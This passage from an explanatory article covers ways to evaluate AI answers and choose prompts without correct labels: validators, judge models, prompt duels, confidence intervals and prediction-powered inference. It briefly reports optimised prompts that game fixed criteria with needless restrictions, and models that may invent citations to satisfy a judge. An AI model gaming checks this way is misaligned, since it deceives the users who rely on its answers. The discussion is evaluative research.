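The leaderboard lists no model released in 2026, so it can't show how much judges have improved. Some improvement is reasonable to expect, since when asked the simple question, o3-mini was only about 1.1 times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one, while the stronger o3 was about 1.7 times as likely. Better answers would also help. If half the answers were correct instead of 13 percent, and the acceptance rates stayed the same, the two-model validator would have a precision of about 82 percent. But a stronger model's wrong answers may be harder to spot, which would raise *f*.

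The 2026 evidence on problems that models can't reliably solve is not very encouraging. In Son and colleagues' tests on research-level mathematics, consequence-based utility outperformed a judge. An open model acting as judge was about 1.7 times as likely to give an above-average score to a correct solution as to a wrong one. o3's ratio on the exam a year earlier was about the same, although the two tests differ too much for a close comparison.

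Models do even worse at deciding which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart.

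Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal about 77 percent of the time. The models scored between 41 and 60 percent, where guessing would give 50. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, and more reasoning raised its score from 48 to 60 percent. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so nearly all the models were indistinguishable from guessing. These included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

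Some of the failures have identifiable causes. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of the two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to the question that had prompted a proposal, even though the researchers' rubric in their instructions advised against this. Fable 5 scored 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and its overall 60 percent come from the same setup, it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right. A result that far below chance suggests that the model consistently favored something the researchers didn't value, which would be easier to correct than random guessing.

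There is also some doubt about what the test measures. Nobody knows which proposals would have led to good research, so the labels are opinions. Before any discussion or filtering, the researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time. A reader commenting on *TASTE* on the online forum LessWrong objected that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while the models did little reasoning and couldn't search the web. The objection is fair, and hasty judgments on both sides may partly explain a low score. They can't explain all of it, because the researchers still agreed with each other much more often than the models agreed with them.

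Models do much better when they are given the results of testing their ideas. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them and reported the results, and the model used those results to plan the next ones. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computation as the best human expert on each problem to reach the same score, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of an expert's attempt. The efficiency estimate is imprecise, ranging from 1.15 to 4.37 times the expert's efficiency.

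The two tests require different skills, so a direct comparison would be unfair. But a model running experiments gets feedback when an assumption fails, while a model judging research proposals does not. Models judging answers to unsolved questions usually don't get that feedback either. When part of an answer can be tested, for instance by running a program or calculating a special case, having the model do that is probably better than asking for its opinion of the whole answer.

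### Saving expert time

A validator can be useful even if most of the answers it accepts are wrong, because it reduces the number of answers experts have to read. On the exam, an expert reading all 500 answers would have found one correct answer for every 7.7 read, compared with one for every 2.5 when reading only those the two-model validator accepted. On the unsolved questions, the validator passed 193 of the eight models' 4,000 answers, so the experts could skip 95 percent of them.

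However, the two-model validator also rejected most of the correct answers on the exam, 49 of 65. This matters a great deal to someone with a single question, but little to someone searching a large collection of open problems for a few that a model has solved, because any success is welcome and the rejected answers took little effort to produce. A rejection is also weak evidence that an answer is wrong, since 11 percent of the rejected answers were correct, compared with 13 percent of all the answers and 40 percent of the accepted ones.

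A firm with thousands of contract questions could use a validator to choose which answers its lawyer reads. The lawyer would also need to read some of the rejected answers so that the firm could estimate how many good ones it was rejecting. There is a statistical limit to how far the validator's verdicts can replace the lawyer's in estimating how often the model is right.

The business owner has only one question but can still use the first of the three checks. The owner can paste the model's four paragraphs into a new conversation, ideally with a model from another company, and ask what question they answer. If the reply is "Are liability caps generally enforceable?", with no mention of lost records or a cap set at the fees paid, the advice is probably too general to rely on. The owner can then look up the citations and ask the second model for specific errors of fact or logic, which are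 easier to follow up than a verdict. If these checks find no problems, the answer is worth showing to a lawyer but isn't yet safe to act on.

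## Choosing prompts for a black-box API without known answers

Besides checking the answer, a user can change the prompt, and its wording can matter a great deal. In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025) had a model track seven objects as people swapped them. The model was right 50 percent of the time with no added instructions and 64 percent of the time with the best prompt they found without using correct answers.

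Suppose a firm has 5,000 supplier contracts and wants to use a model to predict whether each liability cap would hold against a claim for ordinary negligence. If the firm had correct answers for a few hundred contracts, it could test twenty versions of the prompt on them and keep the most accurate one. Without those answers, it has to rank the versions by a proxy score, such as a reviewer's preference, which favours prompts whose answers look right to the reviewer.

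### What the API hides and changes

Several methods for choosing prompts without labels need token probabilities, which many current models don't provide. Sampling noise also makes prompts harder to compare. If rerunning the same prompt changes a tenth of the answers, a new prompt that changes a tenth of them may have had no effect.

Providers can put their own instructions before the user's text, especially in chat products, so a prompt that works in a chat window may work differently through an API.

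Providers also update their models, sometimes without changing the name. Specifying a dated version gives some protection, as Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) did in *PrefPO* with the 7 August 2025 version of GPT-5. They also found that GPT-5 scored 83.8 percent through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model providers, and 82.4 percent directly through OpenAI. They attribute the difference to the route, but it is only two test items out of 148 and could easily be chance.

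A user can detect changes in a model without knowing any correct answers by periodically rerunning a fixed set of questions and comparing the answers. Suppose two runs on the same day differ on 8 of 100 answers, and a run a month later differs from the first on 25. Something has almost certainly changed, but the user can't tell from this comparison whether the answers got better or worse.

### How much a proxy score can gain

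Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the prompts' true accuracies, *ρ* the correlation between the proxy score and true accuracy, and *m*(*N*) the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard bell curve. Picking the prompt with the highest proxy score then gains, on average,

gain = *ρ* × *σ* × *m*(*N*)

over picking a prompt at random. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove this for choosing among candidate answers, and the same argument covers prompts. It assumes that both quantities follow bell curves. Each prompt's accuracy then splits into a part that the proxy tracks and a remainder unrelated to it. Picking the top score selects for the tracked part, while the remainder is as likely to be bad luck as good and averages out to zero.

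With true accuracies that have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the expected gains in points are:

| Number of prompts | Perfect score (*ρ* = 1) | *ρ* = 0.5 | *ρ* = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 7.5 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

Writing more prompts is a poor substitute for a better proxy. With a correlation of 0.5, the firm would need roughly 6,000 prompts instead of 20 to gain 7.5 points.

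The formula is only a rough guide outside the bell-curve model. Reddy M and Karmakar report one experiment in which a proxy with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved 32 percent of a perfect checker's result. In another, language model judges with a correlation of 0.12 achieved 74 percent. Selection depends on how well the proxy ranks the best candidates, which an overall correlation can overstate or understate.

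Searching through more candidates can even make the result worse. In the smallest experiment, the candidates were short computer programs, and the proxy score depended only on surface features such as length and which commands appeared together. As the number of candidates grew, the highest proxy score kept rising, but that candidate's true score peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell. With 2,048 candidates, the program with the highest proxy score gave the right output on 10 percent of the tests, while the one chosen by a checker that ran the programs did so on 83 percent.

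The winner's score will also overstate its accuracy, even when the score comes from real labels. Suppose twenty prompts are all 70 percent accurate and the firm tests each on 50 labelled contracts. Chance alone gives each result a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or 6.5 points. The best of the twenty will therefore score about 70 + 1.87 × 6.5, or 82 percent, though it is no better than the others. This assumes the prompts' errors are independent; if the prompts fail on the same contracts, the score will be less inflated. If the true accuracies do vary by the 4 points assumed above, the winner will score about 84 percent in the test, but its true accuracy will be about 74. Researchers who try many prompts and report the best can reach false conclusions the same way. To estimate the winner's accuracy fairly, the firm needs to test it on contracts that it didn't use to choose the prompt.

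### Scoring prompts by the spread of their answers

An early label-free method came from Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*. They chose the prompt with the highest mutual information between the inputs *X* and the model's answers *Y*:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*X*).

*H* is entropy, the measure of spread used earlier for groups of answers. *H*(*Y*) is high if the model gives a variety of answers across the whole set of inputs, and *H*(*Y*|*X*) is low if it is confident about each one. The score therefore favours prompts that lead to confident answers that differ from case to case. Here is how it works for a yes-or-no question about 100 contracts, half of which should get a yes, with entropy in bits:

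| What the model does with this prompt | *H*(*Y*) | *H*(*Y*\|*X*) | Score | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers every question correctly, with certainty | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Gives the opposite of every correct answer, with certainty | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Always says yes, with certainty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Gives yes and no equal probability every time | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

The first two rows get the same score because the formula doesn't compare the model's answers with the correct ones. A prompt that made the model answer yes for contracts longer than ten pages and no for the rest would also get a perfect score if half of the contracts were that long.

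The method still worked well on GPT-3. Sorensen and colleagues wrote 20 prompts for each of eight tasks, such as judging whether a film review was positive. On average, the selected prompt closed 90 percent of the gap between the average prompt's accuracy and the best one's, and on three tasks it was the best. Models of that period often failed by giving nearly the same answer to everything or by spreading probability over several answers, and both faults lower the score. Current models probably fail in these ways less often, so the score may be less informative now. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that high mutual information doesn't guarantee high accuracy.

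The calculation needs the probability of each possible answer. Without token probabilities, a user could estimate these probabilities by asking repeatedly, but testing 20 prompts on 500 inputs, with ten samples each, would take 100,000 calls. Global entropy, a variant that needs fewer calls, uses only the final answers and picks the prompt whose answers are most evenly spread.

In *Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis*, Yang, Kim and colleagues compared these and several other methods on 13 tasks with 100 prompts each. None was best on every task. Of the existing methods, global entropy did best on average, and the prompts it chose reached 88 percent of the best prompt's F1. But, as its definition suggests, it did badly when the correct answers were unevenly distributed. If only 5 percent of the firm's caps are unenforceable, it will favour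 a prompt that calls half of them unenforceable.

Yang and colleagues raised the 88 percent to 95 percent by combining parts of different methods. They designed the combinations after seeing results on the same 13 tasks, so the improvement on a new task may well be smaller, for the same reason that the best of twenty prompts looks better than it is.

### Letting the prompts vote on the answers

A user who has no answer key can make a rough one from the model's own answers. In *Zero-Label Prompt Selection*, Liao, Zheng and Yang (2022) ran every candidate prompt on the same unlabelled questions and combined the answers to each question into a pseudo-label, which they treated as correct. They then chose the prompt that agreed with the pseudo-labels most often. Across 11 language tasks, the chosen prompts averaged 63.5 percent accuracy, compared with 60.7 percent for a typical prompt. When a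 plain majority vote produced the pseudo-labels, the average was 63.0 percent. The vote needs only text output, but Liao and colleagues also used probabilities to discard weak prompts beforehand.

In one task, the model had to judge whether one sentence followed from another. The prompt that agreed most with the pseudo-labels was also the most accurate of the nine candidates. A small labelled set was less useful because five prompts tied for the top score on it, though their true accuracies ranged from 73 to 86 percent. The prompt with the highest agreement matched 95 percent of the pseudo-labels but was right only 86 percent of the time. The agreement rate is useful for ranking prompts but overstates their accuracy, because the model makes some of the same mistakes whichever prompt it gets.

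The method also depends on most of the prompts being reasonably good. Liao and colleagues replaced some candidates with deliberately bad ones. Selection still beat the average prompt by about 4 points when half the candidates were bad, but by only about half a point (51.5 percent against 50.9) when 80 percent were bad.

A prompt that corrects a common error scores poorly under this method. Suppose nineteen of the firm's prompts lead the model to apply a repealed rule, and the twentieth tells it to check whether the rule is still in force. The twentieth prompt's answers will differ from the majority vote on exactly the contracts where they are right. *On Unsupervised Prompt Learning for Classification with Black-box Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) keeps only confident answers as pseudo-labels, which removes guesses but leaves confident mistakes.

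### Duels between prompts

Voting suits short answers that a program can compare. For longer ones, a language model can judge which of two outputs is better. The Prompt Duel Optimizer, the method that Wu and colleagues developed, finds a prompt this way:

1. A language model writes 20 candidate prompts after seeing unlabelled example questions.
2. Two of the prompts are each run on the same question, and a judge model sees both outputs in random order. If the answers differ, it picks the one it thinks is correct. If they match, it picks the one with better reasoning.
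3. The program records the result and uses the record so far to choose the next pair.
4. After rounds 10 and 20 of 30, the program drops the ten prompts with the worst records, and a model writes ten new variants of the three leading prompts. This step is called mutation.
5. The winner is the prompt that beats the largest number of others in more than half of their duels.

Twenty prompts form 190 pairs, but each run has only 750 duels, so spreading them evenly would give about four per pair. The program instead uses Thompson sampling, which concentrates on pairs whose outcome is still in doubt. If one prompt has beaten another *W* times and lost *L* times, the program draws a plausible value for its true win rate from the Beta(*W* + 1, *L* + 1) distribution. The draw is above one half 81 percent of the time after three wins and one loss, and almost always after thirty wins and ten losses.

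The program first finds the prompts that could still plausibly beat the most opponents and uses these random draws to choose one. It then picks an opponent that this prompt hasn't clearly beaten yet, again using draws to favour the one most likely to win. A promising prompt that has been in few duels therefore keeps being chosen, while a prompt that loses consistently soon stops being chosen.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on 16 reasoning tasks, using Llama 3.3 both to answer and to judge. It scored highest among the label-free methods on 13 of them. At least four of those wins were by less than one percentage point, but some of the others were large. The table gives accuracy in percent for one task the method clearly won and the three on which another method did better. The last column shows the accuracy when correct answers were used to choose a prompt from the same pool.

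| Task | No added prompt | Chosen by duels | Chosen with labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work out who is lying | 76.6 | 94.2 | 97.9 |
| Name a shape from its drawing commands ("Geometric") | 43.4 | 59.8 | 71.2 |
| Put seven objects in order from clues | 73.9 | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| Identify the type of error in a translation | 69.8 | 68.1 | 69.5 |

On the last two tasks, the winning prompt did worse than the plain question with no prompt added. A better judge would hardly have helped, because even selecting with the labels didn't find a prompt in the pool that beat the plain question. The candidates should therefore always include the plain question.

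Prompt selection failed on the Geometric task for a different reason. When two prompts led to different answers, the judge picked the correct one only 59 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent on the lying task. Wu and colleagues fixed a pool of 20 prompts and tracked the true rank of whichever prompt was leading. With an ideal judge, the best prompt was in the lead by round 4. With Llama as the judge, the leader's true rank stayed at around sixth to eighth, because more duels can't correct a judge that keeps preferring the wrong prompt.

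Even this poor judge gave a gain of 16 points over no added prompt. This may be because, under the gain formula, a weak proxy can still help when the prompts differ greatly in accuracy. The gain was 11 points smaller than it would have been with labels, but the user could not have known that.

Replacing Llama with a stronger judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, raised the judge's accuracy on Geometric from 59 to 87 percent and led to better prompts. Wu and colleagues recommend using an expensive model to find the prompt and a cheap one to answer the thousands of questions that follow. This makes sense for a firm trying to save money, but it doesn't help someone whose questions are hard enough that they already use the strongest model available, since they have no better judge.

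Comparing two outputs also seems to work better than scoring each one. In a separate test on questions people had typed into a search engine, choosing prompts by pairwise preference beat choosing them by average score on a 1 to 5 scale in seven of eight comparisons.

### Rewriting prompts from feedback

Singhal and colleagues also use a judge to compare outputs, but in their method, PrefPO, the judge explains its choice. A second model then uses the explanation to rewrite the losing prompt, and the new version joins the pool. The judge sees only the outputs, so it can't favour a prompt for its promising instructions. In the main experiments, GPT-5 judged outputs and rewrote prompts for 15 rounds, while the weaker GPT-4o answered the questions.

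On six of nine reasoning tasks, PrefPO without labels came close to its results with labels. Average accuracy was 83.9 percent without labels and 87.5 percent with them. In the "no labels" runs, the judge and the rewriting model worked without correct answers, but the final prompt still appears to have been chosen by its accuracy on a labelled validation set of about 100 questions per task. A user with no labels couldn't choose a prompt this way and would probably get a worse one.

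Singhal and colleagues measured each step separately on two tasks. In one, the model had to decide whom a pronoun refers to, as in "The chief told the counselor that they took the day off." Without labels, the judge picked the better prompt only 42 to 54 percent of the time, depending on how many examples it saw, even though ties counted as correct. The average rewrite lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points, although each change came with a sensible explanation.

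The other task used instructions that a program can check, such as a limit of 300 words. On this task the judge was right 82 percent of the time, and the average rewrite raised the success rate by about 14 points, again without labels. The criteria state the word limit and anyone can count the words, whereas judging the pronoun requires knowing the answer. For the firm, tuning can probably get the model to quote the clause, name the governing law and stay on the question, but it is much less likely to improve the legal conclusion.

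### Prompts that game the criteria

Optimising a prompt against fixed criteria can also produce what Singhal and colleagues call prompt hacking, where the optimised prompt includes restrictions that nobody asked for because they make a pass more likely. For a task that required at least 50 sentences, the optimised prompt specified exactly 65. For a poem that had to end with a particular sentence, the optimised prompt ran to about 4,000 characters and banned quotation marks, apostrophes and accented letters.

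That prompt came from TextGrad, an older method that repeatedly revises a single prompt in response to a model's criticism. On 148 instruction-following tasks, a language model flagged 86 percent of TextGrad's prompts as hacked, compared with 37 percent of PrefPO's. Telling PrefPO to make only minimal changes lowered its figure to 31 percent, but the share of tasks on which the final prompt passed every check in all 20 runs also fell, from 82 to 76 percent.

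The flagging model also flagged 13 percent of the original prompts, which no optimiser had changed, so the absolute rates are probably too high. Some flagged restrictions are also harmless, such as asking for 250 words when the limit is 300, which leaves a sensible margin. But a restriction can make answers worse in ways the criteria don't measure. If the firm's judge gives higher scores to answers with citations, for example, tuning may lead to a prompt that requires at least five authorities per answer, and the model may supply weak or invented ones where only two exist.

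Twenty successful runs are also weaker evidence when the prompt was chosen from many. A prompt that works 90 percent of the time has only a 12 percent chance of passing 20 runs in a row, but if fifteen such prompts are tested, the chance that at least one passes all 20 is 86 percent. The chosen prompt needs another set of runs before anyone relies on its perfect record.

### Standards that change while people read

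Users who try to avoid these problems by grading outputs themselves against a written list of requirements tend to revise the requirements as they read. Shankar and colleagues (2024) call this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*. In their study of nine practitioners, participants needed criteria to grade outputs but worked out those criteria partly by grading.

The firm's manager might start by requiring every answer to cite a statute. After ten answers, the manager notices that some cite the law of the wrong state and adds a requirement about jurisdiction. The new requirement improves the grading, but the first ten answers were graded without it, so the comparison between prompts A and B is unfair if A's outputs came first.

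As grading standards drift, a manager who already likes one prompt may also unknowingly come to value whatever that prompt does well. To prevent this, the manager can let the standards change while grading one batch of outputs, then keep them fixed and grade every prompt again on a new batch, without seeing which prompt produced which output.

### A procedure for a user without labels

Before tuning anything, the firm can find out how much the choice of prompt could matter. Two prompts can differ in accuracy only on questions where their answers differ. If they give the same verdict on 96 percent of the contracts, neither can be more than 4 points more accurate than the other, whatever the correct answers are. When all the prompts agree that closely, the firm should keep the simplest one and spend its effort on checking the answers. Otherwise, the evidence supports a procedure like this:

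1. Set aside three random batches of contracts: one for settling the criteria, one for choosing the prompt and one for a final comparison.
2. Write five to ten prompts that differ in substance, such as one that asks for the exception most likely to defeat the cap. Include the plain question. A longer list adds little unless the proxy score is good, and gives more opportunities for a prompt to win by luck.
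3. Read outputs from the first batch, revise the criteria, and then fix them.
4. On the second batch, discard prompts that produce faults the firm can see for itself, such as misquoted clauses, citations that don't exist or contradictory answers to equivalent questions.
5. Test the judge before using it. Take answers whose quotations someone has looked up, make copies with a misquotation, and see whether the judge prefers the originals. A judge that does so only about half the time is useless here. One that passes may still miss legal errors, which are harder to spot.
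6. Have the judge compare the remaining prompts in pairs on the same contracts, showing each pair of outputs in both orders. A strong model from another company is a reasonable choice, since judges tend to favour their own answers.
7. Compare the winner with the plain question on the third batch. If the judge prefers the winner on 55 contracts out of 100, the difference is well within chance, and the plain question is the safer choice. Read the winning prompt as well, and remove restrictions that serve no purpose.
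8. Record the model's version and save the answers, so that a later run can reveal a change. In the tests by Sorensen and colleagues, prompts chosen on one model usually beat the average prompt on another, so an update won't necessarily make the chosen prompt useless. It is still worth repeating the final comparison.

The firm can then say that its prompt produces fewer visible faults and that a tested judge prefers its answers. It can't give an accuracy figure for the prompt, because the procedure never used correct answers. If the firm can afford a few hours of a lawyer's time, a good place to start is the contracts on which the final two prompts give different verdicts.

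## What a small set of expert-checked answers adds

A lawyer who reads only the contracts on which two prompts disagree can find out which prompt is better, but not how often either is right, because the prompts may make the same mistake on the contracts where they agree. To estimate each prompt's accuracy, the lawyer has to check answers drawn at random from all 5,000 contracts.

### What a random sample establishes

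Suppose the lawyer checks 100 random answers and finds 80 correct. The natural estimate of the model's accuracy is 80 percent. Its standard error, which measures how far such estimates typically fall from the truth, is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

where *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number checked. Here it comes to 4 percentage points. About 95 percent of samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the truth, so the accuracy is probably between 72 and 88 percent. The size of the collection hardly matters, and 100 checks would give about the same precision for 5 million contracts. Halving the margin takes four times as many checks.

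That margin relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), the result that averages of many independent draws roughly follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this method usually makes the margin much too small when there are fewer than a few hundred items. If 27 of 30 answers are correct, the formula gives a range of 79 to 101 percent, even though accuracy can't exceed 100 percent. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives 74 to 97 percent.

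The formula fails if all 30 answers are correct, because the standard error is then zero, which implies certainty that the model makes no errors. A better approach is to find the highest error rate that could plausibly produce a sample with no errors. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* checks is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *e* is about 3/*n*. So if 30 checks find no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 10 percent, or 500 wrong answers in the firm's 5,000. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes 300 checks with no errors.

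None of this works unless the sample is random. If the lawyer picks the shortest contracts, the result describes only short contracts. The sample also has to come from the right group, so to measure a validator's precision, the lawyer should check a random sample of the answers it accepted. Recall is harder to measure when correct answers are rare. If 5 percent of answers are correct, 100 random checks would find only about five correct answers to estimate it from.

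### Correcting the model's own count

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines expert-checked answers with the model's verdicts on a large set of items, which would be wasted if only the checked items were used. The method takes the model's average over the large set and subtracts the model's average error on the checked items.

Suppose the firm wants to know what share of its archived contracts cap liability without an exception for fraud. A model reads 10,000 of these documents and marks 30 percent as positive. Lawyers then check another 200, drawn at random from the same archive. The model marks 62 of these (31 percent) as positive, but the lawyers find only 50 (25 percent), so the model is six points too high. The corrected estimate for the archive is 30 − 6, or 24 percent. In symbols,

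estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*x*ᵢ) − (1/*n*) Σ (*f*(*x*ⱼ) − *y*ⱼ).

Here *f* is the model's verdict and *y* is the lawyers' (1 for positive, 0 for negative). The first sum covers the *N* unchecked documents and the second covers the *n* checked ones. The checked sample measures the model's bias toward marking too many documents, whatever the cause.

The 95 percent margin is

±1.96 × √(*σ*²(*f* − *y*) / *n* + *σ*²(*f*) / *N*),

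where *σ*² is the variance, a measure of spread. With 10,000 unchecked documents the second term is tiny, and running the model on a million more would barely help. The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the number of documents the lawyers check and from how much the model's errors vary from one document to the next. The size of the bias doesn't matter. A scale that always reads two kilograms too high needs only one known weight to correct it, whereas a scale that is sometimes high and sometimes low needs many.

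The same six-point bias can therefore leave very different margins:

| The model's errors on the 200 checked documents | Lawyers' labels alone | Plain correction | Weighted correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 wrongly marked, 4 missed | ±6.0 points | ±4.4 | ±3.9 |
| 36 wrongly marked, 24 missed | ±6.0 points | ±7.6 | ±5.8 |

In the second row, the plain correction gives a worse estimate than using the experts' labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by taking a weighted average of the two estimates. The weight depends on how informative the model's verdicts are, and the last column shows the result with the best weight.

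The firm must also keep the model and prompt fixed once it has seen the labels. Using the 200 labels to choose a prompt would inflate that prompt's score on them and make the correction too small.

### How many labels a judge can replace

The same method can estimate how often a model's answers are right. A language model judge marks every answer as correct or wrong, an expert checks some of them, and the firm corrects the judge's total. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much expert effort this can save. If *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the expert's, even an unlimited supply of free verdicts multiplies the effective number of expert labels by at most

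1 / (1 − *ρ*²).

They prove that no unbiased method can do better if the expert checks a simple random sample and every verdict is yes or no.

The paper's main result is that *ρ*² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with the expert at least half the time, but no more often than the model being evaluated answers correctly. The factor is then at most two, so 100 expert labels combined with the judge's are at most as informative as 200 expert labels alone.

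When most answers are correct, a judge can reach high agreement with experts just by approving everything. If a model is right 90 percent of the time, the best possible judge with 90 percent agreement never accepts a wrong answer but rejects a ninth of the correct ones. The squared correlation (*ρ*²) between its verdicts and the experts' is 0.44, so adding its verdicts to 100 expert labels gives about the same precision as 180 expert labels alone.

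The result assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as giving one. Where checking is much easier, the gain can be larger, and a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could make a set of expert labels as informative as one up to four times its size. But Dorner and colleagues rarely saw large gains in practice. On a multiple-choice knowledge test and a set of chatbot comparisons, yes-or-no verdicts more than doubled the effective number of labels only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. They also found that dividing the questions into groups before sampling seldom gets past a factor of two for the strongest models.

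The factor-of-two theorem doesn't cover hard questions, because on those a judge can easily agree with the expert more often than the model is right. The general formula still applies, but the gains are small. At a base rate of 5 percent, the hypothetical validator that is right nine times out of ten would make 100 expert labels as informative as about 134. The exam results for the best validator that Nie and colleagues built imply about 106. That validator would therefore save almost no expert time in estimating how many answers are correct, although it was useful for finding the correct ones.

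*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) suggests using a judge only if *ρ*² is at least 0.4 and treats one below 0.2 as too poor to use. It also sets a minimum of 15 expert labels. The two rows of the table above have *ρ*² values of 0.58 and 0.07.

Arawjo's simulations suggest that the correction is needed even when a judge agrees closely with people, although many researchers skip it for that reason. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because even a small systematic bias can look statistically significant when the judge's scores contain little random noise.

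Comparing two models or two prompts needs particular care. Given a validator's recall *r* and the share *f* of wrong answers it accepts, the firm can estimate the base rate from the share of answers that the validator accepts:

base rate = (share accepted − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

With *r* = 0.9, *f* = 0.1 and 14 percent of answers accepted, the formula gives a base rate of 0.04 / 0.8, or 5 percent. Values of *r* and *f* measured on one prompt may not hold for another. If a new prompt makes wrong answers more persuasive and raises *f* to 0.12, the validator will accept 15.9 percent of the answers, and the formula with the old *f* will give a base rate of 7.4 percent when the true one is still 5. The same change in *f* causes a larger error when *r* and *f* are closer together.

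*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports this problem in a comparison of two open models on biology questions. For one judge, *r* − *f* was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. Reusing one set of labels for both models led to a confident conclusion in the wrong direction. The lawyer should therefore check answers from both prompts.

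### Wrong conclusions from model-written labels

Social scientists now use language models to label thousands of texts and then test hypotheses on the labels. *Language Model Hacking*, an essay on the risks of this practice, discusses a September 2025 study in which Joachim Baumann, Dirk Hovy and colleagues repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies. They used 18 models and several prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. One task was to classify sentences from British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. A researcher could then use these labels to test whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing positions than Labour ones.

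Baumann and colleagues tested 2,361 such hypotheses twice, once with the human labels and once with a model's. They counted the model's conclusion as wrong if it found a significant effect that the human labels didn't show, missed one that they did show, or reversed its direction. GPT-4o, the best of the 18 models, found a false effect in 26 percent of the cases where the human labels showed none, although the test was meant to do so only 5 percent of the time. Where the human labels did show an effect, GPT-4o missed it in 32 percent of cases and reversed its direction in 4 percent. Giving equal weight to cases with and without an effect, its conclusions were wrong about 31 percent of the time. The smallest models were wrong about 50 percent of the time.

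Accurate labels didn't guarantee correct conclusions. In one task, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 of 0.93 and still led to a wrong conclusion half the time. This can happen because a hypothesis test compares groups. A model that mislabels one party's sentences slightly more often than the other's can create a false difference between the groups or hide a real one, even if it labels nearly every sentence correctly.

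Deliberate manipulation was easy. For 94.4 percent of the hypotheses with no effect in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant effect. A dishonest researcher could also have hidden 98.1 percent of the real effects and reversed 68.3 percent of them. Even when choosing only from the seven best models, the researcher could have produced a false positive for 69.7 percent of the hypotheses with no effect.

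Yet when Baumann and colleagues analysed what predicted accidental errors, prompt choices accounted for less than 1 percent of the explained variance. Certain kinds of prompt, such as detailed ones or ones with examples, were hardly safer on average than others. The two findings are compatible because a manipulator needs only one prompt that happens to give the desired result on a single hypothesis. If each attempt had an independent 26 percent chance of a false positive, ten attempts would produce at least one 95 percent of the time. Real attempts overlap, so it takes more of them, but most tasks offered about 90 combinations.

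The small share may also understate how much prompts matter. All the predictors together explained only 15 percent of the variance, and labelling accuracy, which the analysis counted separately, probably absorbed some of the effect of better prompts. The manipulator could switch models as well as prompts, and *Language Model Hacking* suggests that the choice of model is probably the largest source of variation.

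Expert labels helped, but not always as the theory behind statistical corrections would suggest. Using 100 human labels alone controlled false positives better than using far larger sets that mixed human and model labels without a correction. Those mixtures had false positive rates of 30 to 38 percent. Statistical corrections lowered the rates, and one correction reached the intended 5 percent with 100 human labels. But the corrected analyses missed or reversed real effects up to 60 percentage points more often than the uncorrected mixtures. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall rate of wrong conclusions was about 20 percent, lower than with any method that used a model. Adding a strong model's labels reduced the overall risk only when human labels were very scarce.

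A weighted correction should in theory never do worse than the human labels alone, and *Language Model Hacking* calls the poor results surprising. It also cites a study by Eddie Yang and colleagues in which one correction typically needed 800 to 1,000 human labels before it helped. A plausible explanation is that the theoretical guarantees assume large samples. With 100 labels, the correction is a noisy estimate, and it can add little when the model's labels correlate only weakly with the human ones.

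There are good reasons not to take the 31 percent figure as a general error rate. The study treats the human labels as correct, though some may be less accurate than a good model's. About half of the hypotheses came from splitting texts by whether they contained a certain keyword. Few researchers would do this, and the keyword can directly influence the model's labels. *Language Model Hacking* points out that few social differences are exactly zero, so some of the "false" effects may be real. The models are now old and had to answer in at most 20 tokens, which left no room for reasoning. The finding about manipulation is more robust, because significant effects in opposite directions can't both be right.

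The firm could make the same mistake without being dishonest. A manager who suspects that one supplier's contracts are riskier might keep adjusting the prompt until the results match that suspicion. The firm can prevent this by settling on the model and prompt before looking at the comparison. A lawyer could also check a random sample of contracts from that supplier and from the others, which would test the suspicion without depending on the prompt.

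### Discarding the answers most likely to be wrong

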